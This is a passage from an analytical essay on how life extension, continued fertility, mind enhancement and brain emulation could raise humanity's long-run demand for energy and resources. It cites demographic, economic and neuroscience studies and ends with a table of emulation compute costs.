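People also become more numerous by dying later. If the number of births stays the same from year to year, the number of people alive settles at

N = B × L,

where B is births per year and L is the average lifespan. With 100 million births a year and a lifespan of 80 years, there are 8 billion people. If everyone lived to 160 instead, there would eventually be 16 billion. The population would take 80 years to double, and then it would stop growing. The worked example's endowment, a ten-thousandth of the Sun's output, allows for 29 doublings, and doubling the lifespan would use up one of them.

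Kuruc and Manley, in *The ethics, economics, and demographics of delaying aging*, apply the same reasoning to a hypothetical treatment that delays ageing by 20 years. That is a quarter of an 80-year life, so the population would end up about 25% larger than without the treatment. If everyone used the treatment from 2050, world population would peak around 2100 instead of in 2086, the year the UN projected in 2022. It would then decline, because there would still be too few births to sustain it.

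Over a few decades, lower mortality can increase a population as much as higher fertility. *Investments in health and mortality reduction to address population decline* estimates that Bulgaria, projected to have 5.4 to 5.5 million people in 2050, would have 6.3 million if its death rates fell to Japan's level and 5.9 million if its fertility rose immediately to replacement. In China, higher fertility would make the larger difference by 2050. After that, the effect of higher fertility grows relative to that of lower mortality, because the additional children go on to have children of their own.

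Kuruc and Manley see the extra people as a benefit. They estimate that 20 more healthy years would raise income per head by at least 50%. Half of this gain would come from having more people of working age, and half from larger populations producing more ideas and sharing fixed costs. Most of the gain would disappear in a fully automated economy, where the additional people would still claim a share of output but add little to it.

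### If nobody died

Gavrilov and Gavrilova (2010), in *Demographic Consequences of Defeating Aging*, consider the extreme case in which there are no deaths at all. Suppose that each woman has F children over her whole life and that half of them are girls. Each generation is then F/2 times as large as the last. If F is below two, the generations shrink, and their sum approaches a limit:

1 + F/2 + (F/2)² + … = 1 / (1 − F/2).

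| Children per woman | Size of each generation relative to the last | Eventual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 2 times the first generation |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 4 times the first generation |
| 1.8 | 0.9 | 10 times the first generation |
| 2.0 | 1 | No limit, steady growth |
| 2.2 | 1.1 | No limit, exponential growth of about 0.3% a year |

These multiples are too high for a real population, which includes many people who have already had their children. If a population of 8 billion started with 100 million births a year, and births fell by a quarter every 30 years, as they would with 1.5 children per woman, only about 10 billion more people would ever be born. Without any deaths, the population would level off at around 18 billion, a little more than double its starting size.

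With exactly two children per woman, the same population would grow by 100 million a year forever. This would eventually crowd the Earth, but the worked example's endowment would support this growing population for 38 billion years, far longer than the Sun will last. Kuruc and Manley expect slow, linear growth like this if people choose never to age and fertility stops falling, but this is true only if fertility settles very close to two.

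If women had more than two children on average, the population would grow exponentially even if people still died at 80. Ending death would make little difference, because young people greatly outnumber the old in a growing population. At 1% growth a year, it would make the population about 1.8 times as large, and the endowment would run out after roughly 1,940 years instead of 2,000.

### If people also stayed fertile

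All of this assumes that people have their children early and then stop. Women now have to stop by about 50, but a treatment that halted ageing might also keep the ovaries working, and laboratory-made eggs could let women have children at any age. F would then have no natural upper limit.

If every couple had one child every hundred years, each person would add half a child per century, so the population would grow by about 0.5% a year and double about every 139 years. The worked example's endowment would last about 4,000 years. Only one couple in ten would have a baby in any given decade, which would look like a collapse in births by today's standards. If couples instead had a child every 25 years, starting at 25, the population would grow by half every 25 years, or 1.6% a year, and the endowment would last about 1,230 years.

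Accidents, violence and some infections would still kill people who did not age. If people lived 1,000 years on average, about 0.1% of the population would die each year. The population would then stay steady if each couple had one child every 500 years.

The timing of births therefore has a large effect on population size. If 8 billion people with thousand-year lives had two children per couple, spread evenly over their lives, the population would stay at 8 billion. If they had both children at around 30, there would still be 100 million births a year, and the population would rise to 100 billion before levelling off.

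Nobody knows whether people would keep having children for centuries. Most parents today stop well before they have to, and many might feel that they had finished. But parents whose children had been independent for a hundred years might well want to raise another, and selection would favour people who kept having children. Today's low fertility reduces the population only because people die, so if nobody died, even very rare births would increase it.

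### Simulations of life without ageing

Gavrilov and Gavrilova also projected Sweden's population a hundred years ahead, starting from the people living there in 2005 and keeping fertility at that year's level of about 1.8 children per woman. In their scenario with no ageing after 60, the yearly risk of death stops rising at that age. The risk for Swedes aged 60 was about 0.7%, so people who reached that age would live for roughly another 140 years on average. The projected population grew by no more than 22% over the century, according to *An Interview With Leonid Gavrilov And Natalia Gavrilova* (2018).

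An earlier version of the study stopped ageing at 50, when the risk of dying is less than half as high. According to its abstract, which appears in Fight Aging!'s *There is No Overpopulation*, Sweden's population would grow from 9.1 million to 13.3 million in 50 years. The abstract gives this as a 35% increase, but the two figures imply 46%. The abstract also says the population could shrink if some people refused the treatment.

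The Swedish results are reassuring for one century in one country with low fertility. They don't show the effect of people having children after 50, and a hundred years is too short to show the full effect of 200-year lives. Fertility also matters more than the small increase suggests. Sweden's fertility rate has since fallen to 1.43, according to Surf Wiki. With no deaths, the formula above gives an eventual multiple of 3.5 at that rate, compared with 10 at 1.8. When the interviewer asked about the whole world, Gavrilov and Gavrilova said they would need a separate study and the answer would depend on future fertility.

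A 2015 model did cover the whole world, and it added economic factors such as energy use and retirement, according to Fight Aging!'s *A Demographic Model of a World with Negligible Senescence*. Aubrey de Grey, a prominent campaigner for research against ageing, wrote that the projected growth "only rather modestly exceeds" the baseline. But de Grey's foundation had sponsored the study, and the forum post *What happens when we defeat aging* suggests he played down its results.

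The philosopher John K. Davis is less optimistic about very long lives. His *Life Extension and Overpopulation* (2023) uses a formula that includes deaths from causes other than ageing. He finds that a life expectancy of 120 would not add much to the population at the fertility rates of rich countries, while one of 1,000 could cause severe overpopulation even at very low fertility. This is compatible with the Swedish projection, which covers a shorter period and much shorter lives. Davis is also concerned with crowding on Earth. Eighteen billion people might be too many for the planet, but they would use only a tiny part of the worked example's endowment.

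Some writers expect that longer lives would themselves reduce births. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* (2025) points out that birth rates fell even faster than deaths when malaria killed fewer children, and that long-lived countries such as Japan and Italy have shrinking populations. It infers that longer lives would probably reduce the burden of population. The malaria example is weak support, because parents have a reason to plan fewer births when more children survive, but not when an 85-year-old lives to 120.

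### How close is radical life extension?

Average lifespans are still rising in most rich countries, but more slowly than before. The epidemiologist S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues studied the longest-lived populations and the United States in *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (2024). Life expectancy in the longest-lived places rose by only 6.5 years between 1990 and 2019, Slashdot reported. The team expects 5.3% of girls and 1.8% of boys recently born there to reach 100. Andrade and colleagues (2025) forecast that no generation born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries would live to 100 on average.

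Gains in life expectancy have slowed because medicine has already prevented most early deaths. Saving an infant can add 80 years of life, while curing an 85-year-old's cancer may add only a few before the patient dies of something else. Most deaths in rich countries now occur between the ages of 65 and 95, as *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished* notes. To raise life expectancy much further, doctors would have to slow ageing itself.

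Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* replies that past gains came from treatments, such as blood pressure drugs, that didn't address the causes of ageing. The blog campaigns for research into treating those causes, but it is right that a trend produced by the old treatments can't rule out faster gains from a new kind. So far the best results are in animals. Kuruc and Manley cite a 25% longer healthy life in mice given rapamycin, which doctors use to prevent transplant rejection. In 2025 Gkioni and colleagues lengthened mouse lives by about 30% with a combination of rapamycin and a cancer drug.

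There is much less evidence from humans. In January 2026 Life Biosciences announced that the FDA had cleared the first human trial of partial reprogramming, which tries to return old cells to a younger state. The trial will mainly test safety in patients with damaged optic nerves. No treatment has yet been shown to slow ageing throughout the human body, so there is no medical evidence that people could live for several centuries. But today's pace of research may be a poor guide to an economy in which machines do research better than people.

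### Fewer long lives or more short ones?

Overpopulation is the first objection supporters of radical life extension hear, according to *Bailey on the life extension debate* (2010). The philosopher Peter Singer made a version of this objection in a 1991 essay. He imagined a drug that doubles the human lifespan in a world that can't hold more people, so fewer children can be born. The extra years would be good, but slightly less good than the first 75 or so. Singer concluded that we should not develop the drug, because the people it kept alive would take the place of others who would have been happier.

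Suppose the world has room for 8 billion people. It could have 100 million births a year and lives of 80 years, or 50 million births a year and lives of 160 years. People live the same number of years in total either way. If the second 80 years of a life are worth 90% as much as the first, the world with longer lives contains 5% less well-being.

This conclusion depends on counting the happiness of people who would never exist. The philosopher Russell Blackford replied in 2009 that Singer had used the wrong test, and that a benevolent person would choose to develop the drug even in Singer's own scenario. Later years also might not be worse if people stayed healthy. The conclusion also assumes that the population is already at its limit, since otherwise people who live longer displace nobody. People with the endowment in the worked example would not face Singer's choice for a very long time,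 though people confined to Earth might face it sooner.

The public seems to disagree with Singer, at least about moderately long lives. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes an unpublished survey of 198 Britons, in which 69% preferred a world of 2 million people who live for 100 years to one of 64 million who live for 75. The smaller world contains about a twenty-fourth as many years of life. The preference for longer lives weakened in scenarios where people already lived to 150. The same article notes that the philosopher John Harris, who thinks we have a duty to extend life, would rather limit births than lifespans if overpopulation became a problem.

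### Davis's Forced Choice

Davis proposes to limit births only among people who use life extension. Under the version called Forced Choice, each person must choose between the treatment and having children. Orbiter's *The Ethical Conundrum of Life Extension* gives two justifications. The first is that governments may restrict liberty to prevent harm to others, and overpopulation would harm those who could not afford the treatment or did not want it. The second is that people who take the treatment have consented to its conditions, since they could have kept a normal lifespan and had as many children as they liked.

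Davis also tried to count what is at stake for each group. Reason's *Radical Life Extension and the Problem of Malthusian Hells* sets out his example of 100 people, whose preferences he estimated by intuition:

| What they would choose | People | Years of life each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment and children | 31 | 500 | 15,500 |
| Treatment without children | 19 | 500 | 9,500 |
| Children without treatment | 50 | 100 | 5,000 |

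The 31 people who want both outweigh everyone else by 15,500 life-years to 14,500, even though satisfying them would lead to a Malthusian world. Reason attributes this result to total utilitarianism. The result is also fragile, because the totals would be equal if one of the 31 joined the other group.

Forced Choice would be very effective at limiting population growth among people who accepted it. If half of each generation took the treatment and had no children, the other half would need to have about four children per woman to keep births from falling. If they had only two per woman, each generation would be half as large as the last. The population would then eventually level off, even if the treated half lived forever. A government could therefore allow treated people some children, perhaps one each, or require long gaps between births.

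The obvious moral objection is to the penalty. Someone who wanted both a child and a long life would have to give up several centuries of life to become a parent, which makes the consent less free than it sounds. Enforcement would be ugly too. If the treatment had to be repeated, clinics could easily refuse it to anyone who broke the rule, but they would be condemning a parent to die of old age for having a baby, and a government might be unwilling to do that. Davis rejects the related objection that radical life extension would be wrong because societies would probably fail to impose any such limits. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, in a review of Davis's book *New Methuselahs*, thinks that Davis plays down the possible bad effects on society more generally.

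Kuruc and Manley suggest a milder rule for the distant future, under which people who chose not to age would have to compensate for any harm that population growth caused. People could then have both children and long lives if they could pay, though the rule would favour the rich unless everyone had a similar income.

Neither rule would restrain people who refused the treatment. Under Forced Choice, a community that lived for 80 years and had six children per woman could keep growing by more than 3% a year, and would soon outnumber people who lived for a thousand years and had no children. Emulations need not age, so they would not need the treatment, and a clinic could not control their numbers by withholding it.

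## Would enhanced people each want more?

Births and longer lives change the number of people, but total demand also depends on how much each person claims. A moderate rise in claims would do little harm. In the worked example, the endowment would last 2,000 years at 1% growth, and multiplying every claim by ten shortens that by only 230 years. But a fixed endowment could never satisfy a claim with no upper limit, even if the population stopped growing.

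### Wants with and without a ceiling

A want is satiable if more resources eventually do almost nothing more to satisfy it, as with food. A positional good is worth having because others have less of it or none, as with first place in a race. Other wants are unbounded and grow in step with resources. For example, someone who wants to plant as many forests as possible can always use more land.

These differences determine how much people would gain from a larger share. Shulman and Bostrom's policy A gives humans all resources, while policy C gives them a ten-thousandth. If the resources are the Sun's output, policy C's share is about two billion times the energy people use today, by Nachtrieb and Smith's figures.

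| How benefit rises with resources | Gain under policy C, as a share of the gain under A |
|---|---|
| Levels off early | Nearly 100% |
| Each doubling adds the same amount | About 70% |
| With the square root of resources | 1% |
| In proportion to resources | 0.01% |

Even in the last row, people under policy C would be vastly better off than anyone alive now, but they would still have a strong reason to fight for a larger share. Enhancement threatens the small-share argument mainly because it could move people down this table.

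### Keynes, Hirsch and Bostrom on needs

The economist John Maynard Keynes drew a similar distinction in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). Absolute needs are those we feel whatever other people have. We feel relative needs only if satisfying them makes us superior to others, and Keynes thought these might be insatiable, since they rise with the general standard of living. He expected people to satisfy their absolute needs within a century and then turn to other purposes. By then, he thought, living standards in progressive countries would be four to eight times higher, and people might work fifteen hours a week. Keynes assumed "no important increase in population", and he listed the power to control population first among the things that would determine how soon abundance arrived.

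World population has quadrupled since 1930, yet Keynes was right about growth. Output per head in Britain and the United States is roughly four to six times its 1930 level. But Americans in work still average about 35 hours a week over the year, and Germans about 26. In *Labor's Paradise Lost* (Project Syndicate), the historian Robert Skidelsky blames inequality, because the well-off took most of the productivity gains after the 1980s. That can't be the whole explanation, since many of the well-off didn't cut their hours either. Kuhn and Lozano's *The Expanding Workweek?* (2008) found that long hours had become more common among American men, especially highly educated and well-paid ones.

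The economist Fred Hirsch took up relative needs in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He separated the material economy, whose output can keep growing, from a positional economy of goods that are scarce by nature or that crowding spoils, such as senior jobs and quiet suburbs. He expected richer societies to want relatively more positional goods, spend more time competing for them and pay a growing share of output for them, as The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* explains. The article suggests the same could happen in an AI utopia, where housing might absorb much of the new wealth.

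People care about relative income. In *Is More Always Better?*, Solnick and Hemenway (1998) asked students and staff at Harvard to choose between two imaginary worlds. About half preferred a world where they earned $50,000 and others earned $25,000 to one where they earned $100,000 and others earned $200,000. Few would accept less holiday time in order to have more than others.

Positional wants do not always use up resources. If everyone bids more for the same hundred beach houses, buyers pay sellers more, but the houses need no more energy than before. Competition is more wasteful when people win by consuming more. If the longest yacht brings the most status, each owner has a reason to build a longer one, even though the ranking would be the same if they all agreed to build yachts half as long. Bostrom similarly describes some competition as a failure of coordination in *Deep Utopia*.

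Bostrom also gives three reasons why people might keep wanting more even when they are wealthy, according to the Readsome app's summary of *Deep Utopia*. Technology could create expensive new needs, such as life extension. Altruists could always find more suffering to relieve or more joy to create. People could also keep competing for status, which stays scarce even with the most advanced technology possible, according to ToSummarise.com's *New Book Summary*.

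### What people do with more money

In *High Income Improves Evaluation of Life but Not Emotional Well-Being*, Kahneman and Deaton (2010) seemed to find a point at which people have enough. In American survey data, daily mood stopped improving above a household income of about $75,000, although people's overall rating of their lives kept rising. For *Experienced Well-Being Rises with Income, Even above $75,000 per Year*, Killingsworth (2021) used a phone app to ask 33,391 employed Americans how they felt at random moments, and found no such limit on mood.

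The two sides reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as mediator, in *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (2023). Among the unhappiest 15% to 20% of people, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then levelled off. For most others it kept rising with the logarithm of income, and among the happiest 30% it rose faster above $100,000. The earlier survey did not show the continued rise because its questions measured degrees of unhappiness better than degrees of happiness.

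But median happiness rose by only about five points out of 100 between incomes of $15,000 and $250,000, which is about four doublings of income. At that rate, making someone a thousand times richer would add about 12 points. The comparison also doesn't prove that money causes the difference, and lotteries provide better evidence on that question. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) found that large prizes made Swedish winners more satisfied with their lives for over a decade, with smaller effects on happiness.

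If the benefit people get from wealth grows logarithmically, their wants never reach a ceiling, because a billionaire would gain as much from doubling their wealth as a poor person would. Looking at what rich people spend and own can help show whether demand for resources levels off in practice.

Rich people spend a smaller share of their income than poorer people do. *Do the Rich Save More?* (Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes, 2004) estimated that American saving rates ranged from under 5% in the poorest fifth of households to over 40% in the top 5%. But someone who saves 40% of a $10 million income still spends $6 million. In Norway, *Saving Behavior Across the Wealth Distribution* (Fagereng and colleagues, 2019) found that rich and middle-wealth households saved similar shares of their income, excluding capital gains. The rich grew richer largely because they kept assets that had risen in value.

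Unspent wealth is still a claim on resources. Carroll (1998) argued in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* that saving for old age or for heirs can't explain how much the richest people accumulate, and that they seem to value wealth itself or the power and status it brings. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggest that if full automation means capital no longer needs workers, those who save the most could end up owning almost everything. A few people with modest tastes could therefore claim most of the available resources without consuming them.

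Physical consumption better supports the idea of a ceiling. Energy use per head in the United States fell from about 12 kilowatts in the late 1970s to a little over nine in 2023, while real output per head roughly doubled. Part of the fall came from importing goods that other countries had used energy to make. The American level also isn't a natural limit, since Qatar, where energy is cheap, uses around 20 kilowatts per person.

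The lives of the very rich suggest how much further energy use per person could rise. A large private jet burns about 1,700 litres of fuel an hour. If it flies 300 hours a year, it uses about 560 kilowatts averaged over the year, roughly 60 times the total for an ordinary American. The million watts per person that Shulman imagined would cover the jet and leave plenty for several houses. With today's kinds of consumption, everyone could live like a billionaire on a ten-thousandth of the Sun's output for about 1,500 years if the population grew 1% a year.

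### Would an AI economy run out of things to sell?

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas considers the opposite worry, that people would want too little. He describes an island where ten owners each want ten fish and ten coconuts a day. Once machines replace all the workers, who then have no income, the owners buy only 200 items, although the machines could produce 10,000. The economy shrinks because nobody with money wants the rest. This would support the small-share argument, since 2% of what the island could produce fully satisfies the owners.

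Imas thinks such a collapse is unlikely. In one numerical example, output falls by nearly half, but only because he assumes that owners spend 20% of any extra income, workers spend 90%, and savings do not become investment. He calls full satiation "a big assumption", because people keep finding new things to want, such as air conditioning and video games. AI might add personal companions, virtual worlds and longer lives.

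His example of a satiable want is artificial light, which became 40,000 times cheaper between 1800 and the 1990s without a 40,000-fold rise in use. But in *Seven Centuries of Energy Services*, Fouquet and Pearson (2006) estimate that the average Briton used 6,500 times as much light in 2000 as in 1800. Tsao and Waide (2010) report in *The World's Appetite for Light* that societies have spent roughly 0.7% of their output on light for three centuries. If people always spend the same share of their income on something, their demand for it grows in proportion to their income. There must be some limit, since a room can be too bright, but it is at least thousands of times the amount of light the average Briton used in 1800.

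New products can also keep extra money valuable when the benefit from each existing product is limited. Trammell's working paper *New Products and Long-Term Welfare* develops this idea. Suppose, for example, that a person divides spending C evenly among n products, and that spending x on one of them brings a benefit of x/(1 + x), which is always below one. The total benefit is nC/(n + C). With ten products, raising C from 10 to 1,000 only raises the benefit from 5 to 9.9. If the number of products also rises to 1,000, the benefit reaches 500. If machines did the inventing, an economy might produce new goods very quickly, though people would need time to enjoy them.

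### More time to spend it in

Extra spending benefits a rich person less and less, mainly because their time is limited. No one can take two holidays at once. Hall and Jones (2007) use this limit in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* to explain why rich countries spend so much on medicine. A third car adds little to a year that is already comfortable, but another year of life adds a whole year's enjoyment. They projected that the best share of American spending to devote to health would probably exceed 30% by the middle of this century. In *The Value of Health and Longevity* (2006), Murphy and Topel valued the increase in life expectancy since 1900 at over $1.2 million for a representative American in 2000.

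By thinking faster, people could have more experience in the same amount of time. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than humans, and perhaps millions, given enough hardware. At low speeds, doubling the hardware would give a mind nearly twice the experience in the same period. Further acceleration would require disproportionately more hardware only near the limits of technology.

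Suppose that someone has resources R each calendar year and lives s subjective years in that time. Each subjective year costs p for upkeep and x for everything else, so s(p + x) = R. If a year with spending x is worth u(x), the total benefit is

s × u(x) = R × u(x) / (p + x).

The best choice of x maximizes u(x)/(p + x) and does not depend on R. A richer person therefore buys more years at the same standard of living. Although u has diminishing returns, the total benefit is proportional to R until the person reaches the highest possible speed.

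The table takes p as 1 and u(x) as ln(1 + x), with a maximum speed of 1,000 times normal.

| Resources R | Benefit at normal speed | Benefit with adjustable speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 368 |
| 1 million | 13.8 | 6,900 |
| 1 billion | 20.7 | 13,800 |

Increasing resources from 10 to 1,000 units triples the benefit at normal speed but multiplies it by 100 when speed is adjustable. Once speed reaches its maximum, returns diminish again.

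That maximum also limits the danger. If a mind needed 20 watts at normal speed and proportionally more when faster, running a million times faster would take 20 million watts. In the worked example, each person alive today would have about 4.6 trillion watts, so everyone could run at that speed and the endowment would last about 1,230 calendar years at 1% growth. Many people might not want to speed up. Someone who never aged could get a thousand years of experience by waiting, and a person who ran a thousand times faster than their friends would experience a one-hour visit as lasting more than a month. But if most people sped up, the rest might have to follow to keep their friends or stay competitive.

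### Larger minds

Resources could also make a mind larger. Shulman and Bostrom describe a range from insect-like minds to minds with more computing power than all of humanity. Many tiny minds would produce the most total welfare if a mind's welfare rises more slowly than the resources needed to build it, and a few giant minds would if it rises more quickly. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were best.

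That comparison concerns the best use of resources for the world as a whole, which is somewhat different from what one person would want. Suppose that a mind's welfare grows with its size raised to the power 0.8. Ten times the resources would then bring only 6.3 times the welfare, which favours building many small minds. But a person who cared about their own welfare would still gain a great deal from growing, and policy C would give them less than a thousandth of the benefit of policy A. Diminishing returns would have to be very strong for a ten-thousandth of the resources to be nearly as good for that person as all of them.

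It is unclear whether larger minds would have better lives. Shulman and Bostrom mention that a "more conscious" mind might contain a greater amount of intense experience, but point out that much of the brain contributes little to awareness. Blind people can be just as aware as sighted people, although much of the cortex processes vision. Other goods might increase more with the size of a mind, since a larger mind could understand more, pursue more elaborate achievements and keep up more and deeper friendships.

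Milder enhancement would increase each person's demand for resources much less. A biological brain can't use a million watts, so better memory or a sharper ear for music would mostly change what people did with ordinary amounts of energy. The large increases in the table would probably require uploading, or a very close connection between a brain and a computer.

### Enhancement that makes people want less

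Some people already pay to reduce their own desires by taking semaglutide and similar drugs, which suppress appetite. *The No-Hunger Games* (Hristakeva, Liaukonytė and Feler, 2024) found that American households cut their grocery spending by about 5% or 6% within six months of a member starting one of these drugs. Better health would also reduce demand for healthcare. The United States spends about 18% of its output on healthcare, and people would not need much of that care if they never became ill, though they might spend the savings on something else.

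Virtual goods could reduce demand for resources by far more. A jet in flight uses about 16 million watts, while a computer running a flight simulator uses a few hundred. If the simulation were as good as the real thing, a person could travel constantly on a tiny fraction of today's energy budget. Physical goods would still have some appeal, because many people want to see the actual Grand Canyon, and an original painting has status that a perfect copy lacks.

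Freedom from boredom could raise or lower a person's demand for resources. Shulman and Bostrom observe that boredom and tolerance reduce our delight in repeated pleasures, and that engineered minds need not have these limits. Someone who could enjoy a tenth helping as much as the first might want ten times as much, but someone who never tired of one song would need no others. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, which The Economist discusses, an immortal character called Peer endlessly gives himself new passions, but they require almost no resources. At one point he prefers to think about table legs.

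This kind of technology would let people choose their desires as well as satisfy them. Shulman and Bostrom's extreme example is a mind whose only desire is for at least fourteen stars to exist. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* suggests that altering a brain to find deep meaning in a wildflower would be trivially easy, but some people would see this as cheating. Others might fear becoming a different person.

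People would probably edit the wants they dislike and keep the ones they endorse. A person who is ashamed of envying a neighbour's yacht might remove the envy. Someone who wants to end all suffering in the universe would keep that wish, because without it they would stop working towards that goal. Self-editing could therefore reduce personal consumption and status competition while leaving the most ambitious projects unchanged.

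### Filling galaxies with life

A project is impersonal if its success doesn't depend on benefits to the person who pursues it. Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste* (2003) shows how large such a project could be. Arena Magazine's *a solved world* cites his estimate that each second of delay in settling space means the loss of 10^29 potential human lives. That figure assumes the lives are those of minds running on computers, and his estimate for biological humans is about 10^14. He concluded that a utilitarian should care even more about avoiding extinction than about settling space quickly.

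Someone who wants as many good lives as possible values each additional galaxy as much as the first, so no small share can satisfy them. Keynes partly foresaw this problem when he wrote that it would remain reasonable to be "economically purposive for others" after it had stopped being reasonable for oneself.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives a good reason not to call such projects needs. In *Preference and Urgency* (1975), he imagines a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man may want the monument more than food, but that doesn't give him as strong a claim to help with building it as he would have to help with getting food if he were hungry. By this standard, a guaranteed minimum should cover food, health and a good life, but not a galaxy for everyone whose project would use one. People with such projects might reply that a life without them would not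 be a good one. That could justify giving everyone some resources for their own purposes, but not an unlimited claim, since two people with unlimited claims could never both receive what they were owed.

Even if these projects are not needs, they affect whether people will accept a small share of resources. Few people seem to devote most of their resources to impersonal goals now. Americans have given roughly 2% of national output to charity for decades, even as the country has grown richer. But people might give more once they had everything they wanted for themselves, and a few very rich enthusiasts would be enough to create large claims on resources.

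Impersonal goals do make compromise easier in one way, because people can achieve them without owning the resources. Someone who wants the galaxies full of happy life would be nearly satisfied under policy C if the digital minds filled their 99.99% with happy lives. The serious conflicts would arise between people with incompatible goals. An environmentalist who wanted distant galaxies left untouched could not share them with someone who wanted to fill them, though the two might agree to divide them.

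## What would it cost to run an emulated human mind?

Emulated minds could need more resources than any case described so far, because they could grow and speed up, but they might also need the least. An affluent person uses 10 kilowatts, of which only about 100 watts run the body, including 20 for the brain. An uploaded person could do without most of the rest but would need a computer to do the brain's work. The computer could use anywhere from a few watts to a third of the power the world now uses, depending on how much detail it has to model.

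### What an emulation has to reproduce

An emulation has to reproduce the brain processes that cause someone's behaviour, not just imitate the behaviour. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model could write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either contain the memory or report that it had none.

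Nobody knows how finely an emulation must reproduce these processes. To emulate an old computer, a programmer must copy its stored bits but not the electric currents in its circuits, because the currents affect the results only through the bits. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, call this scale separation and assume that the brain has it at some level. For example, the chemistry inside a synapse (the junction between two neurons) might matter only through its effect on the strength of the signal. They think emulation would be infeasible if the brain, like a turbulent fluid, has no such level.

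Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power and memory that a human brain would need at different levels of detail, running at normal speed.

| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Memory in terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network population | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 |
| Spiking network | Firing of each neuron, state of each connection | 10^18 | 8,000 |
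| Electrophysiology | Also voltages and ion currents within neurons | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| Metabolome | Also concentrations of chemicals within neurons | 10^25 | 1 million |
| Single molecules | Position and velocity of every molecule | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 |

The number of operations per second is the number of parts, times the operations each part needs per time step, times the number of steps per second. An emulation at the electrophysiology level has 10^15 small sections of neurons, each needing 1,000 operations per step, and runs 10,000 steps per second, for a total of 10^22 operations per second. This level takes 10,000 times as many operations as a spiking network but only 25% more memory.

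The estimates came from a 2007 workshop in Oxford. In an informal poll, most participants expected the right level of detail to lie between the spiking network and the metabolome, which differ by a factor of ten million in the computing power they require. Two thought less detail might be enough. Two others thought the first emulations might have to track protein complexes within cells, though later ones could be simpler.

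### Matching the brain's abilities

Discussions of AI often use much lower figures. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimates how many operations per second would be enough to perform any task the brain can. He finds 10^13 to 10^17 plausible, thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, and gives a probability below 10% that more than 10^21 would be needed. He stresses that neuroscientists have no consensus on this. AI Impacts (2015), a group that collects such estimates, found published figures from 10^12 to 10^28.

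Carlsmith's estimate is about what the brain can do, and leaves out consciousness and personal identity. A computer that met his standard could do someone's job without having any of that person's memories. We can therefore use his estimate to work out the cost of machine labour, but someone who uploads to go on living needs an emulation of their own brain. They might even pay for more detail than is needed to reproduce their behaviour, to be more confident that the result would be them.

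Some of the difference between the two sets of figures comes from how the program works. Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking network updates each of 10^15 connections a thousand times a second. At ten operations per update, this takes 10^19 operations a second, and Carlsmith points out that their figure of 10^18 doesn't seem to follow from their own method. Most of these updates would be unnecessary, because a connection has little to do until a signal arrives. If each connection carried one signal a second on average, a program that computed only when signals arrived would need about 10^16 operations a second. Two emulations with the same biological detail could thus differ a thousandfold in the computation they need.

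### How far brain emulation has come

No one has emulated a human brain, or even a mouse brain. Researchers have had a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, since 1986. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, recent models reproduce the worm's zigzag crawling but only a small part of what it can do.

The fruit fly is the most complex animal whose adult brain researchers have fully mapped. Its brain has about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. In 2024 Shiu and colleagues used this map to build a model of the whole brain. They used very simple neurons and adjusted a single number to fit the data. The model predicted how neurons respond in the circuits for feeding and grooming, and experiments on real flies supported many of its predictions. But it had no body, and it left out most of the chemical signals that change how neurons respond.

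Research on mammals is much further behind. The largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain. The largest human sample is the same size, which is less than a millionth of a brain, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Some computer clusters have simulated nearly as many neurons as a human brain has, but these were hardware tests that used simplified neurons and did not copy any particular person's wiring.

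A map also doesn't show how strongly neurons affect one another. To measure this, researchers have to stimulate living neurons and record their activity, and nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to remain extremely difficult in mammals. They suggest learning how structure determines function in small animals, then applying the results to maps of larger brains.

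Making an emulation would be expensive at today's prices. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 for young zebrafish. At that rate, mapping a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Current methods also require cutting the brain into thin slices after death. Each person would need only one scan, but running costs would continue for as long as the emulation operated.

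AI might do much of the remaining research. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts. They thought brain simulations were the type of computer system most likely to be capable of experience, but expected machine-learning systems to become capable of it first. The sample probably overrepresented people who take digital minds seriously, though this matters less for their view of which type will come first.

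### From operations to watts

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip in wide use since 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second on 700 watts. Newer chips need less power per operation, especially for low-precision arithmetic, but the improvement is small compared with the range of the estimates.

| Operations per second | Power with H100 chips | Compared with an affluent person's 10 kW |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 7 watts | 1/1,400 |
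| 10^15 | 0.7 kilowatts | 1/14 |
| 10^17 | 70 kilowatts | 7 times |
| 10^18 | 700 kilowatts | 70 times |
| 10^22 | 7 gigawatts | 700,000 times |
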